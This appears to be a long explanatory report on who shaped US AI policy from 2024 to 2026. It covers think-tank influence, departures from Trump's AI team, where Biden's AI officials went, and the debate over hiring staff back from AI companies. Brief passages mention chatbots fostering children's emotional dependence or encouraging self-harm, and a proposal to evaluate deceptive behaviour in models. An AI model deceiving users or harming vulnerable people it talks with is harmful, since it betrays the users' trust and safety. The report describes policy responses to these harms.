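- Yusuf Mahmood, the policy director, who had been a law clerk for Senator Todd Young and had worked part-time on AI at RAND;
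- Dean Ball, two months out of the White House;
- Shea Throckmorton, the campaign director, a former congressional aide.

Stewart said that the team's approach took inspiration from the Action Plan. Heritage had written *Mandate for Leadership* for Reagan to use, whereas here the administration wrote the plan, and AFPI then adopted its ideas and hired one of its drafters. With so few people trained in AI policy, AFPI also hired Mahmood from RAND, even though Republican Senator Ted Cruz had criticised RAND the year before for its part in Biden's AI order.

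The America First Policy Institute's AI agenda, published after the team's launch, goes well beyond the platform's two sentences. The institute rejects both heavy regulation and "blind optimism", meaning speeding up AI with no guardrails. It wants evaluations of deceptive behaviour in American and foreign models, and research to make military AI reliably follow a commander's intentions. It proposes mandates or incentives for companies to publicly report serious security incidents and model test results. It also proposes a worldwide ban on exporting key chipmaking equipment to China, so that Chinese firms couldn't buy it from other countries.

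The document came too late to help officials arriving in January 2025, but AFPI now has a programme and a few people who understand it. The think tank can keep both up to date until Republicans next need them.

### How much did think tanks matter for AI?

On the simplest reading, think tanks hardly mattered. The top jobs went to a former government official working at an AI company and to two investors, one of them a fundraiser. The administration ignored or reversed most of the July 2024 draft, and the think tank with the most alumni in office had no AI team until after the main decisions were made.

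But think tanks could also have mattered in ways that wouldn't show up in a list of full-time employers. Kratsios sat on FAI's board, Ball wrote much of the Action Plan after working at Mercatus, and people credited in Heritage's book later worked on chip exports. Part-time posts and personal contacts take little effort, and people rarely record them, so their influence would be hard to detect even if it were large.

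Ball's case is the best evidence for this second reading. He had no previous government job, fundraising role or technology company to recommend him, and think tanks had paid him while he built a reputation as a writer on AI. The plan he helped write also put noticeably more emphasis on testing and understanding advanced models than the platform had, although Kratsios, Parker and Krishnan may have wanted that too. A think tank connection probably made little difference to Kratsios's appointment or views. The think tanks' contribution was therefore small, and came mainly through Ball, a mid-level adviser who stayed for about four months.

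Republicans could manage with so little because the technology industry was already doing much of a think tank's job. It paid people well and kept them close to the newest systems, and its leaders had direct access to Trump. But companies have little reason to teach the tools government has for handling dangerous AI, so the industry trained few people to use them, and that gap became more important in 2026.

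### The 2026 departures

According to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, Sacks stepped down as AI czar in March 2026 after using up his days as a special government employee. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of outside science advisers. Krishnan left at the end of June. In May he had helped negotiate the testing centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which give the government 30 days to examine each model before its release.

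The people who took over had less background in AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) identified four of them: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council aide who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan. Lutnick and Bessent came from finance and Wiles from political campaigns. Only Baasch had already been working on AI policy day to day.

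They took over just after Lutnick had imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic, in a dispute that led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios thought the controls amounted to a licensing system that could spread to other companies. The controls were among the strongest steps any American government had taken against an AI developer, and the administration imposed them as its best-known AI advisers were leaving. Meanwhile, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were arguing over the Treasury's role. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was also about to leave, which Axios said would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

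In October Trump gave the work to the new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and spent the Biden years in law and finance. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) named Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, as a co-chair. Kupor had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's old firm. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it with Clayton. None of the accounts mentions a leader from a think tank.

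The group has 120 days to make recommendations, and its members disagree about what they should be. Curi wrote that Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some government oversight, while Sacks, who still had influence, and Emil Michael worried that oversight would slow development or protect the largest companies from competition. Wiles has since left her post. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months. Wiles, a campaign strategist, had ended up coordinating AI policy across the government five years after Trump's allies began preparing people for his return.

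Some Republicans are already building institutions for their next period out of power. Krishnan said he would start an outside organisation to work on AI policy. In June 2026, AFPI hired three more officials from the administration for its work on immigration, law and communications (Gillespie, 2026, *Senior ICE, DOJ, White House Officials Join America First Policy Institute*).

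## Where did Biden's AI officials go after January 2025?

Most of Biden's leading AI officials moved to universities and think tanks, and some went to AI companies. Pirate Wires, a technology news site that disliked Biden's approach to AI, found this by looking up 35 of his former staff who had "touched AI policy" and 10 people from a less partisan office in the Defense Department. In its view, they are waiting for a chance to write national policy again and meanwhile arguing that Biden got it right.

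David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI czar, gave a different impression in March 2026 when he wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, reported his post approvingly. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) does describe a tracker that lists more than 100 senior Biden officials in the AI industry. But the tracker covers every department and includes people like a former deputy assistant secretary for European affairs, while Pirate Wires started from people who had worked on AI, so both accounts could easily be right.

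### The new posts

These ten people worked on AI in government under Biden and then took their main jobs outside the companies.

| Official | Government job | Main post afterwards | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI | Assistant professor, Johns Hopkins University | AI and national security |
| Bruce Reed | White House deputy chief of staff | Head of AI, Common Sense Media | Children's safety |
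| Chris McGuire | Deputy senior director for technology, National Security Council | Senior fellow, Council on Foreign Relations | Chips and export controls |
| Saif Khan | Counsellor to the commerce secretary | Fellow, Institute for Progress | Chips and export controls |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Senior policy adviser to the commerce secretary | Fellow, Carnegie Endowment (since left) | Chips and export controls |
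| Daniel Remler | AI policy lead in the State Department's technology office | Senior fellow, Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | AI and foreign policy |
| Vinh Nguyen | Chief responsible AI officer, National Security Agency | Senior fellow, Council on Foreign Relations | AI in intelligence and cybersecurity |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer, US AI Safety Institute | Director of AI and emerging technology, Brookings | Testing and standards |
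| Rob Reich | Senior adviser, US AI Safety Institute | Professor, Stanford University | Ethics and AI governance |
| Asad Ramzanali | Chief of staff, OSTP | Director of AI policy, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Technology policy in general |

The list leans towards people with a public profile. Someone who joined a law firm or advises clients privately would be much harder to find.

None of the ten went to the Center for American Progress, which had sent about a third of its staff into Barack Obama's administration. Most of the think tanks in the table are formally nonpartisan, and several specialise in foreign policy. The Biden White House handled AI risk largely as a national security problem, so its experts had the right background for those institutions. A Republican president could also hire from these think tanks, as Trump did with David Feith of CNAS in 2025.

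At least three of the ten were career officials rather than political appointees. McGuire had worked in government for more than a decade, Tabassi had spent most of her career at NIST, the standards institute, and Nguyen had joined the National Security Agency's student programme at 17. Joe Khawam similarly spent more than ten years as a State Department lawyer, advising on sanctions and export controls, and now runs legal and AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, according to Just Security's *Joe Khawam*. Only Nguyen is known to have been forced out, and the others may have had ordinary reasons for leaving. Either way, outside institutions now employ some people whose knowledge used to be available only to the government, and a Democratic president in 2029 would have to persuade them to return.

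Advocacy groups have hired fewer specialists. ARI's *Team* lists 36 people at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. Of these, Rachel Hovde, the policy director, probably had the old job closest to federal work on AI risk. She was a senior adviser at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls chip exports. Many of her colleagues came from Congress. Doug Calidas was chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Mitch Kominsky was a lawyer for Senator John Barrasso, a Republican. ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman who held senior Pentagon posts under Obama. Experience in Congress is useful to a group that lobbies it, but a transition team would find few candidates at ARI to run model tests.

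None of the ten took a staff job in Congress or a state government, though less prominent colleagues may have. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026, so they had fewer committee staff jobs to fill. They won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and will have more of these jobs to fill from January 2027. So far, the former officials have mostly reached legislators by testifying and by campaigning for bills. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) reported that some Obama and Biden alumni have also started a group to write AI policy for 2028.

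A post outside government may not last until the next election. Phillips-Robins advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo from 2023 to 2025 and then joined Carnegie, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Alasdair Phillips-Robins* now lists him as a former fellow. CNAS (2025) announced Remler's appointment in December of that year, eleven months after Biden left office. A list of where these people work therefore goes out of date fairly quickly, and a party that wants them in 2029 will have to track them through several jobs.

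### Severe risk and other kinds of AI policy

Pirate Wires counted anyone who had worked on AI policy at all, a much broader group than experts on AI risk. Under Biden, AI policy also covered discrimination by algorithms, competition between technology companies and the effect of AI on jobs. A civil rights lawyer's ability to show that a hiring tool discriminates is valuable, but it is of little use for judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

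Ramzanali is an example of a senior official whose expertise is mostly outside AI. He was OSTP's chief of staff and deputy director for strategy, and previously legislative director for Anna Eshoo, a congresswoman whose district included much of Silicon Valley. *Asad Ramzanali* (2025), the biography he gave to a House subcommittee as a witness that June, describes a career across technology policy. He now works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which works on political economy and regulation. He would be a plausible choice to run a science office again, with other people assessing the AI models.

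Raimondo, whose department included the testing institute and the export control bureau, has moved towards labour policy. She is co-leading RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining for workers whose jobs AI may replace. The non-profit is already working on a careers website with Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, according to the Revolving Door Project. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the White House's National AI Initiative Office, is a privacy scholar. Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, left government well before Biden did.

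Seven or eight of the ten people in the table have worked on severe AI risks or on AI and national security. Three of them are mainly chip specialists, and only Tabassi and Reich came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which tested models. In 2024 the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named seven leaders of the institute, so those two are a minority even of its senior staff. The Democrats' publicly visible AI experts seem much stronger on keeping chips from China than on testing what new models can do.

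### The chip specialists

McGuire helped manage the National Security Council's technology directorate from 2022 to 2024. According to his Council on Foreign Relations biography, *Chris McGuire*, he "crafted and implemented" Biden's strategy for protecting American technology, including all the export controls on semiconductors. Other accounts give much of the credit for those controls to Buchanan, Khan and Tarun Chhabra. All four could have played important parts, but official biographies are not good evidence of who did what.

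On 20 November 2025 McGuire testified about chipmaking tools before a subcommittee of the Republican-controlled House Foreign Affairs Committee. A country that can buy these tools may eventually make its own advanced chips instead of importing them. McGuire argues in *Protecting the Foundation* that the controls on the tools are among the strongest levers the United States has in its competition with China. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, testified at the same hearing. By then he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (Ball 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*). A hearing like this lets members of both parties question people who recently worked on policy in government, which is hard to arrange with serving officials because they need permission to speak.

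Khan analysed particular sales. The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists two of his reports from late 2025. The first, from October, assessed what would happen if the United States let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip from its Blackwell generation. The second, published on 7 December, did the same for the H100 and H200, from the older Hopper generation. The government faced both questions. The American Enterprise Institute had once sent Congress a study just after the vote it concerned, but Khan's second report appeared shortly before Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200.

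Trump's decision to allow AI chip sales to China went against what most of Biden's chip experts had worked for. Jon Finer, Biden's principal deputy national security adviser, later appeared before Congress with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. According to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*, Pottinger warned that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" and asked Congress to reverse the decision.

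Phillips-Robins has worked on designing export controls that a Republican administration might accept. The Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule" in its last days, limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Trump's administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025. A Carnegie Endowment article (2025) that month predicted that controls aimed at individual countries would push smuggling from one place to the next, and that officials tired of chasing it might return to something like Biden's three groups: strict controls for countries under arms embargoes, looser ones for a large middle group, and few or none for close allies. The article suggested a simpler version that would correct Biden's mistakes and better fit Trump's priorities.

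Unlike Heritage's *Mandate for Leadership*, which was a plan for its own side, the Carnegie article offered the other side a way to save part of a policy it had just rejected. Such work can have an effect before 2029, but it requires former officials to admit some errors, which may not help their standing in their own party.

Phillips-Robins also wrote *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, which is listed on his AI Frontiers page. He argued that current rules, which try to keep China's chips a generation behind, should instead aim to keep America's total computing power ahead. The difference matters because a buyer can partly make up for slower chips by buying more of them. If one new chip does the work of three old ones, a rule that allows unlimited sales of the old ones may not hold China back much, though China will pay more for electricity and have more trouble connecting the chips.

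### Buchanan and the other party

Ben Buchanan joined the White House on loan from Georgetown but went to Johns Hopkins when he left. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* lists him as an assistant professor at its School of Advanced International Studies. He was special adviser for AI from June 2023 until January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025). In that article, he said he wanted the United States to have some national security uses of AI before China did.

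Ben Buchanan has since spent a good deal of time talking to people outside his party. In 2025 he was on a panel about AI and military power at a symposium of the Federalist Society, the conservative legal network (Federalist Society, *Ben Buchanan*). He also gave a long interview about how a small team in Biden's White House came to focus on computing power, and about the Pentagon's use of the most advanced models (ChinaTalk, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*). Such interviews are useful to a future administration because they record how officials made decisions, which published rules don't explain.

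On 4 May 2026 he and Dean Ball called in *The New York Times* for tighter controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of frontier models. They wrote that they "disagree on plenty" but that the security risks needed a bipartisan response, according to a summary by the AI Law Wiki (2026). Because the two had advised White Houses of different parties, their joint article is harder for either party to dismiss than a paper by one of them alone.

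In the article, Ball and Buchanan were probably arguing for something that the administration had already begun to consider for its own reasons. Google, Microsoft and xAI made their testing agreements with the government the next day, but negotiations with three large companies must have started well before then. The agreements were also voluntary, unlike the audits that Ball and Buchanan wanted. On the day the article appeared, news broke that the White House was considering an order on government oversight of new models, and FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) connected this to concerns about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model.

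Former officials can also help people in office privately. An adviser in Trump's OSTP told Statecraft, an interview newsletter, that he had sought out former staff from every administration since Bill Clinton's second term, which would include Biden's. He said OSTP has no formal power and controls no budget, so he wanted to learn how they had managed to get anything done there. This kind of advice causes no political fight and rarely becomes public, so former officials' knowledge probably gets used more than the published record shows. However, his account is about how to work in the office and doesn't show that anyone took Biden staff's advice on AI risk.

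### Reed and the California law

Bruce Reed, who led work on the AI executive order as Biden's deputy chief of staff, returned to Common Sense Media in March 2025 to run its AI work (Common Sense Media, *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, 2025). Common Sense Media is a non-profit advocacy group that rates films, games and apps for parents. Reed had advised it during part of Obama's second term and Trump's first, when he was also a lead negotiator on California's 2018 privacy law. In the 1990s, he was one of the people Clinton hired from the Democratic Leadership Council.

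Of the people in the table, Reed has done the work most closely connected to an enacted law since 2025, though that law took two attempts to pass. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to make companies show that companion chatbots were safe before offering them to children. Newsom said he wanted to protect children without effectively banning the technology. Common Sense, which had sponsored the bill, responded angrily in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (Common Sense Media, 2025).

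Common Sense then drafted a ballot measure to put directly to voters. OpenAI had a competing one, and the two organisations merged them in January 2026. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the combined measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent on them, and give parents more control. Reed presented its requirements to reporters. A colleague said the measure had the same intent as the original, and Government Technology described it as a move away from restrictions that might have shut children out of AI altogether, which had been Newsom's objection.

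By March, legislators had proposed a new bill, which Common Sense supported in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (Common Sense Media, 2026). Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law requires companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots to children, pay for independent audits and have a plan for users who mention suicide. It also limits children by default to an hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies must alert a child's parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

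Reed deserves only part of the credit for this. State legislators wrote the bill and named it after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, and his death probably did more to win votes than any policy paper. OpenAI's support also removed a powerful opponent. But the law has much in common with the ballot measure, and the prospect of a public vote must have given legislators and companies a reason to settle. Reed thinks states are where progress is possible, because a strong law in California can become a national standard.

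It is less clear how much this supports expertise in severe AI risk. Reed told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, that about a dozen governments already had institutes working on national security and existential risks, but that none of them focused on immediate harms to children. His new institute is meant to fill that gap. It will test products and publish ratings, with an annual budget of $20 million, twice that of the federal government's AI testing centre.

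Some of the skills would be useful at a government testing centre, such as deciding what counts as a failed test, hiring engineers to run it and arguing with a company about the result. Reed says Common Sense also helped to pass California's transparency law for the most advanced models. But an engineer who spends three years checking whether chatbots encourage self-harm will not learn to test whether they can help make a pathogen. In an article that May, *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026), Reed noted that the Trump White House was already bringing back reviews of advanced models and argued that children's products deserved similar attention.

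### The specialists the government lost

Biden's political appointees all expected to lose their jobs, but most of the several hundred AI specialists his administration hired in its last 18 months did not, because they were supposed to serve whoever was president. Bennett (2025) reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that the "AI Talent Surge" had brought in more than 200 of these specialists and that most were gone by late April 2025. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who helped hire about 250 of them, estimated that 10%, or about 25 people, remained.

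Quirarte, who had resigned after 23 days under Trump, was giving an estimate, and the White House didn't respond to Bennett's questions. But his explanation of how it happened is convincing. New federal employees have few protections during their probationary period, and others had fixed-term contracts, so both groups were the easiest to dismiss. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) fired hundreds of recent technology hires and took over the US Digital Service. Musk also closed 18F, a technology office that had helped build the government's free tax-filing program.

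The loss mattered less for AI risk than one might assume from those numbers. According to Bennett, the recruits used AI to shorten waits at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans follow their medical care. The White House's *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem* (2024) adds that some of them helped write policy on the government's own use of AI and make the electrical grid more resilient. Few would have tested a model for dangerous capabilities. Still, a government short of people who understand AI has fewer candidates to train for that work, and fewer people in ordinary departments who would recognise a warning sign.

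Both parties had wanted more AI experts in government. Lynne Parker, who worked for both Trump and Biden, had warned that they were scarce and that private laboratories paid much more. According to Lawfare, a bipartisan group of senators had recommended recruiting through the US Digital Service, which DOGE later absorbed. In April 2025 Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, told agencies to recruit people with experience of building and running AI systems, although the government had just dismissed many people with that experience.

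Mulligan thought the dismissals would do lasting damage, because people would "think twice" about government work if they couldn't count on keeping their jobs. That would be a problem for a Democratic president too. A new administration can promise better treatment, but young engineers will remember that the last promise held for less than two years.

The government has since started hiring again. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* calls a new drive to recruit technologists for fixed terms helpful but not enough. In March 2026, officials expected the federal workforce to remain far smaller than when Trump took office, and political appointees had a larger role in choosing new staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Scott Kupor, who runs the personnel office, defended this as how the process was designed to work.

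Much of the structure that Biden's AI officials worked in remains, though most of them have left. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that Trump's budget office kept the position of chief AI officer in the agencies, along with Biden's purchasing reforms and inventories of government AI use. The officials leading the council of those officers now come from a narrower range of backgrounds, with more emphasis on operations, according to Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*.

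### Revoked clearances

Nguyen, who had been the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer and its chief data scientist for operations, lost his security clearance and his job together. Barnes and Haberman reported in *The New York Times* that on 19 August 2025 the administration revoked the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials, including Nguyen and at least two other senior officials still serving. The agency's acting director, Lieutenant General William Hartman, asked Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, to spare Nguyen, but she refused. WMAL's *NSA Boss Tried to Save Scientist From Clearance Purge* (2025) reports that she accused the group of politicising and leaking intelligence.

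Nguyen probably did not lose a security clearance over work on AI. Many of the 37 had worked on Russia or on foreign threats to American elections, and Nguyen had overseen analysis of election security. There is no sign of a wider campaign against AI experts' clearances. But AI specialists in the intelligence agencies have often worked on other sensitive subjects first, so the government can lose an AI expert over a dispute about one of those subjects.

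Revocations continued in August 2026, when the Pentagon withdrew the security clearance of Frank Kendall, Biden's Air Force secretary. It alleged that he had disclosed classified information about a presidential aircraft, which he disputed (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Revokes Former SECAF Kendall’s Security Clearance*).

Losing a clearance harms a former official's knowledge less than one might expect. According to an explainer by the Council on Foreign Relations, even people with a top secret clearance can see classified information only when they need it for their work. A valid clearance therefore doesn't entitle a professor to read the latest intelligence on Chinese AI. With a clearance, a former official can do classified work for a contractor or advise an agency that wants a second opinion. Without one, they can help only with the unclassified part of a problem.

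A future president could probably restore the clearances, since most legal experts think presidents have broad authority over access to secrets. The threat of losing a clearance may have more lasting effects than the revocations themselves. Career officials who saw what happened to Nguyen, despite his director's support, may avoid subjects that a later administration could hold against them.

### Keeping up from outside

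People who left the US AI Safety Institute lost its early access to new models. Elizabeth Kelly, the director who negotiated that access with OpenAI and Anthropic, left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal (2025)). Tabassi and Reich, who also helped lead the institute, know how it set up its first tests, and Reich described his work there in a public talk in March 2025 (Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*). But the models officials were testing in late 2024 are now several generations old.

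Chip specialists have an easier time. Nvidia publishes the performance of its chips, and the government publishes its export rules, so Khan can estimate the effect of a sale from public information. A model's most dangerous abilities are harder to study from outside, especially before its release. For example, Anthropic at first gave only a limited release to Mythos, a model that had alarmed the White House, so most outside experts had to discuss it without being able to use it.

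Former officials have found several partial solutions to the problem of staying close to current AI systems. Nguyen is a senior technical adviser to Anthropic, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Vinh Nguyen* discloses, and he also co-chairs an industry group on privacy in frontier AI. Advising a company can bring someone close to its current systems while they work mainly for a think tank. It also gives them an interest in that company's success, and the company decides how much they see.

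CNAS has combined people with different kinds of knowledge. It hired Remler, who knows how the State Department negotiates over technology, at the same time as James Sanders, who had studied trends in AI capabilities and computing at the research group Epoch AI. If they work together, neither has to be an expert in the other's subject.

Tabassi's new job at Brookings includes bringing officials and researchers together. In March 2026 she interviewed Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, at an event on workers and national security that also included a panel with a political scientist from RAND (Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026)). An event like this lets a former official hear what worries a senator and gives the senator someone to call about model testing.

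Reed relies on testing and personal contacts. His institute can buy or download the same chatbots that children use, so it doesn't need a company's permission to find out how they behave. He also says he deals directly with "the top people" at AI companies, some of which help fund the institute. He may learn more from those conversations than a think tank fellow could from reading the companies' reports, but he still depends on what executives choose to tell him about unreleased models.

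## Should experts who joined AI companies return to government?

The surest way for a former official to stay close to the newest AI models is to work for a company that builds them. Dozens of former Biden administration officials now do, and some progressives want the next Democratic president to refuse to hire them back, at least for senior jobs that involve AI.

### How many went to AI companies?

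The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, has tried to count the former Biden officials who moved into AI. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior officials when it appeared on 3 August. By 12 August the project had found over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir, a software company with large government contracts. The latest update, on 16 September, still gave the total only as "over 100".

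The researchers searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority from job titles and the scope of each person's work, then checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They counted a firm as an AI company only if its business depended heavily on AI, which excluded firms that merely used AI products.

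That definition is broad. Nine kinds of organisation can qualify, including chatbot developers, chipmakers, lobbying groups, holding companies, venture capital firms with prominent AI investments and consultants with clients in the industry. The project also describes RAISE US, the retraining non-profit that Gina Raimondo co-leads, as an industry-backed group. More than half of the people on the list work outside the four companies above.

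Many of those who joined AI companies also had little to do with AI risk in government. The August newsletter names 13 people who joined the four companies, and only about half had worked on AI, chips or emerging technology. Katrina Mulligan, for example, was a senior Pentagon official for special operations and now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. She may be very good at that job, but nobody would have consulted her in 2024 about whether an AI model could help make a pathogen.

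The project gives no total, so readers can't calculate a share. A hundred people would be about 2.5% of the roughly 4,000 political posts, but the list isn't limited to political appointees, and several people can hold the same post over four years. The searches must also have missed some people. For AI risk, the useful figure would be the share of Biden's specialists who joined companies, which would require a full list of those specialists. Pirate Wires did something similar with the 35 former staff it listed, and found most of the leading ones at universities and think tanks.

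### Some of the people who moved

Tarun Chhabra had one of the most important AI jobs in the Biden White House. He led work on export controls, investment restrictions and data security, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He is now head of national security policy at Anthropic and a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, gives only the Hoover title in the heading of its *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), though the first sentence mentions both positions. A count of former officials at think tanks could therefore include him.

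Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic in March 2025, a month after leaving the US AI Safety Institute. As the institute's director, she had negotiated an agreement for early access to Anthropic's models. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected the agreement, and OpenAI made one too, but critics of the revolving door worry about this sequence. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* gives her title as head of beneficial deployments, which sounds fairly removed from both model testing and lobbying.

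Joel Meyer set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security. He now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies, which presumably includes selling to them.

Some experts advise AI companies while working mainly elsewhere. Ben Buchanan's main post is at Johns Hopkins, but The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* described him in 2025 as an adviser to Anthropic. If he still was in May 2026, that affects how one should read the article he and Dean Ball, who come from opposite parties, published that month calling for mandatory audits of advanced models. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that OpenAI hired Ball the following month to lead a new policy team. Neither connection shows that a company shaped the article, since an employer might hire someone for views it already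 likes.

As Ball's case suggests, the companies recruit Republicans too. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). The companies also recruit from the think tanks that are supposed to be the alternative to working for them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who recently stepped down as president of the Carnegie Endowment, is joining Anthropic to run its policy work and government relations worldwide.

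### The attack from the right

David Sacks made his complaint about Biden's AI staff on 1 March 2026, when he was still Trump's AI czar. He was responding to a clip from a December 2024 podcast. In the clip, the investor Marc Andreessen said Biden officials had told technology leaders they wanted two or three big companies to control AI, working closely with the government. Andreessen said start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". Sacks replied that this was true and that the staff involved had gone straight to Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reproduced the post, which had nearly 60 million views.

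Two days earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a dispute over its military use. Sacks had been criticising the company since at least October 2025, when he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. On this theory, officials and a large AI company frighten the public into accepting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and the company later hires the officials.

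Sacks was right about Chhabra and Kelly. He didn't mention OpenAI, which by August had hired 50% more of Biden's senior officials than Anthropic had. He also offered no evidence that anyone had written a policy in the hope of getting a job. Andreessen's account of the meetings is one participant's recollection, and his firm invests in AI start-ups.

The Revolving Door Project fears nearly the opposite, that former officials will help companies escape regulation. If an official who had worked at Anthropic proposed licences for AI developers, Sacks would see this as evidence of capture, while many progressives would think she was doing her job. So it would be hard to tell from an official's policies whether a company had influenced her.

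### The case for keeping them out

The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration not to appoint people from the AI industry to senior positions, especially in AI policy and procurement. Its first reason is divided loyalty. An official who has friends at an AI company, or hopes to return there, may hesitate to delay the company's new model or give a contract to its competitor.

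The companies also have plenty of influence already. By the project's figures, OpenAI spent about $2.9 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, including payments to outside firms, and Anthropic spent about $5.1 million. Washington lobbyists have earned nearly $300 million from AI work since the start of 2023, according to Bloomberg Government. A former colleague who runs the relevant government office could help a company more than any of these lobbyists.

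Anthropic is also preparing for the 2028 election. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new in-house team that will teach candidates in both parties about AI policy and plan for the party platforms, the conventions and the transition. The same team will run the company's political funding. Think tanks have traditionally done this kind of teaching and planning, but as charities they can't provide political funding. Anthropic says it wants every serious candidate to understand the technology and "the case for governing it well". Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonpartisan group, thinks the aim is to shape regulation or stave it off. If the next president's advisers learn about AI from Anthropic and then hire officials from Anthropic, they may not hear many other views.

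A ban could also affect officials before they leave government. If they know that a job at an AI company will rule them out of the next administration, they will have less reason to please the companies while in office, and some will go to a university instead. But this works only on people who know about the ban, and most of Biden's officials took their new jobs before anyone had proposed one.

The project concedes that Trump's administration may have pushed out senior civil servants who had planned to stay, but argues that well-qualified people can find private-sector jobs outside AI and lobbying. That is fair for a lawyer or a diplomat, but someone whose skill is testing advanced models has far fewer other employers to choose from.

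### The case for hiring them back

Former officials who join AI companies can gain current technical knowledge that think tanks struggle to provide. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, for example, reached only about 40 organisations, so the company's staff were among the few people who could study the model. A government that refuses to hire people who have worked at AI companies has to rely more on what the companies choose to disclose.

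This argument applies to fewer people than it may seem. A researcher who tests models at OpenAI gains knowledge that a government testing centre badly needs, but a public policy manager at Meta learns mostly about Meta's public policy. Employees' knowledge may also be out of date a year after they leave, just as former officials' knowledge is.

Pay is another reason not to treat a company job as a sign of bad faith. AI companies pay far more than non-profits, and their employees often get shares. In October 2026 Forlini reported that Anthropic's upcoming stock market listing could value it at up to $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million. Few think tank fellows could turn that down and wait four years on the chance that their party wins. But anyone with $20 million in one company's shares has an equally strong reason to want the company to do well.

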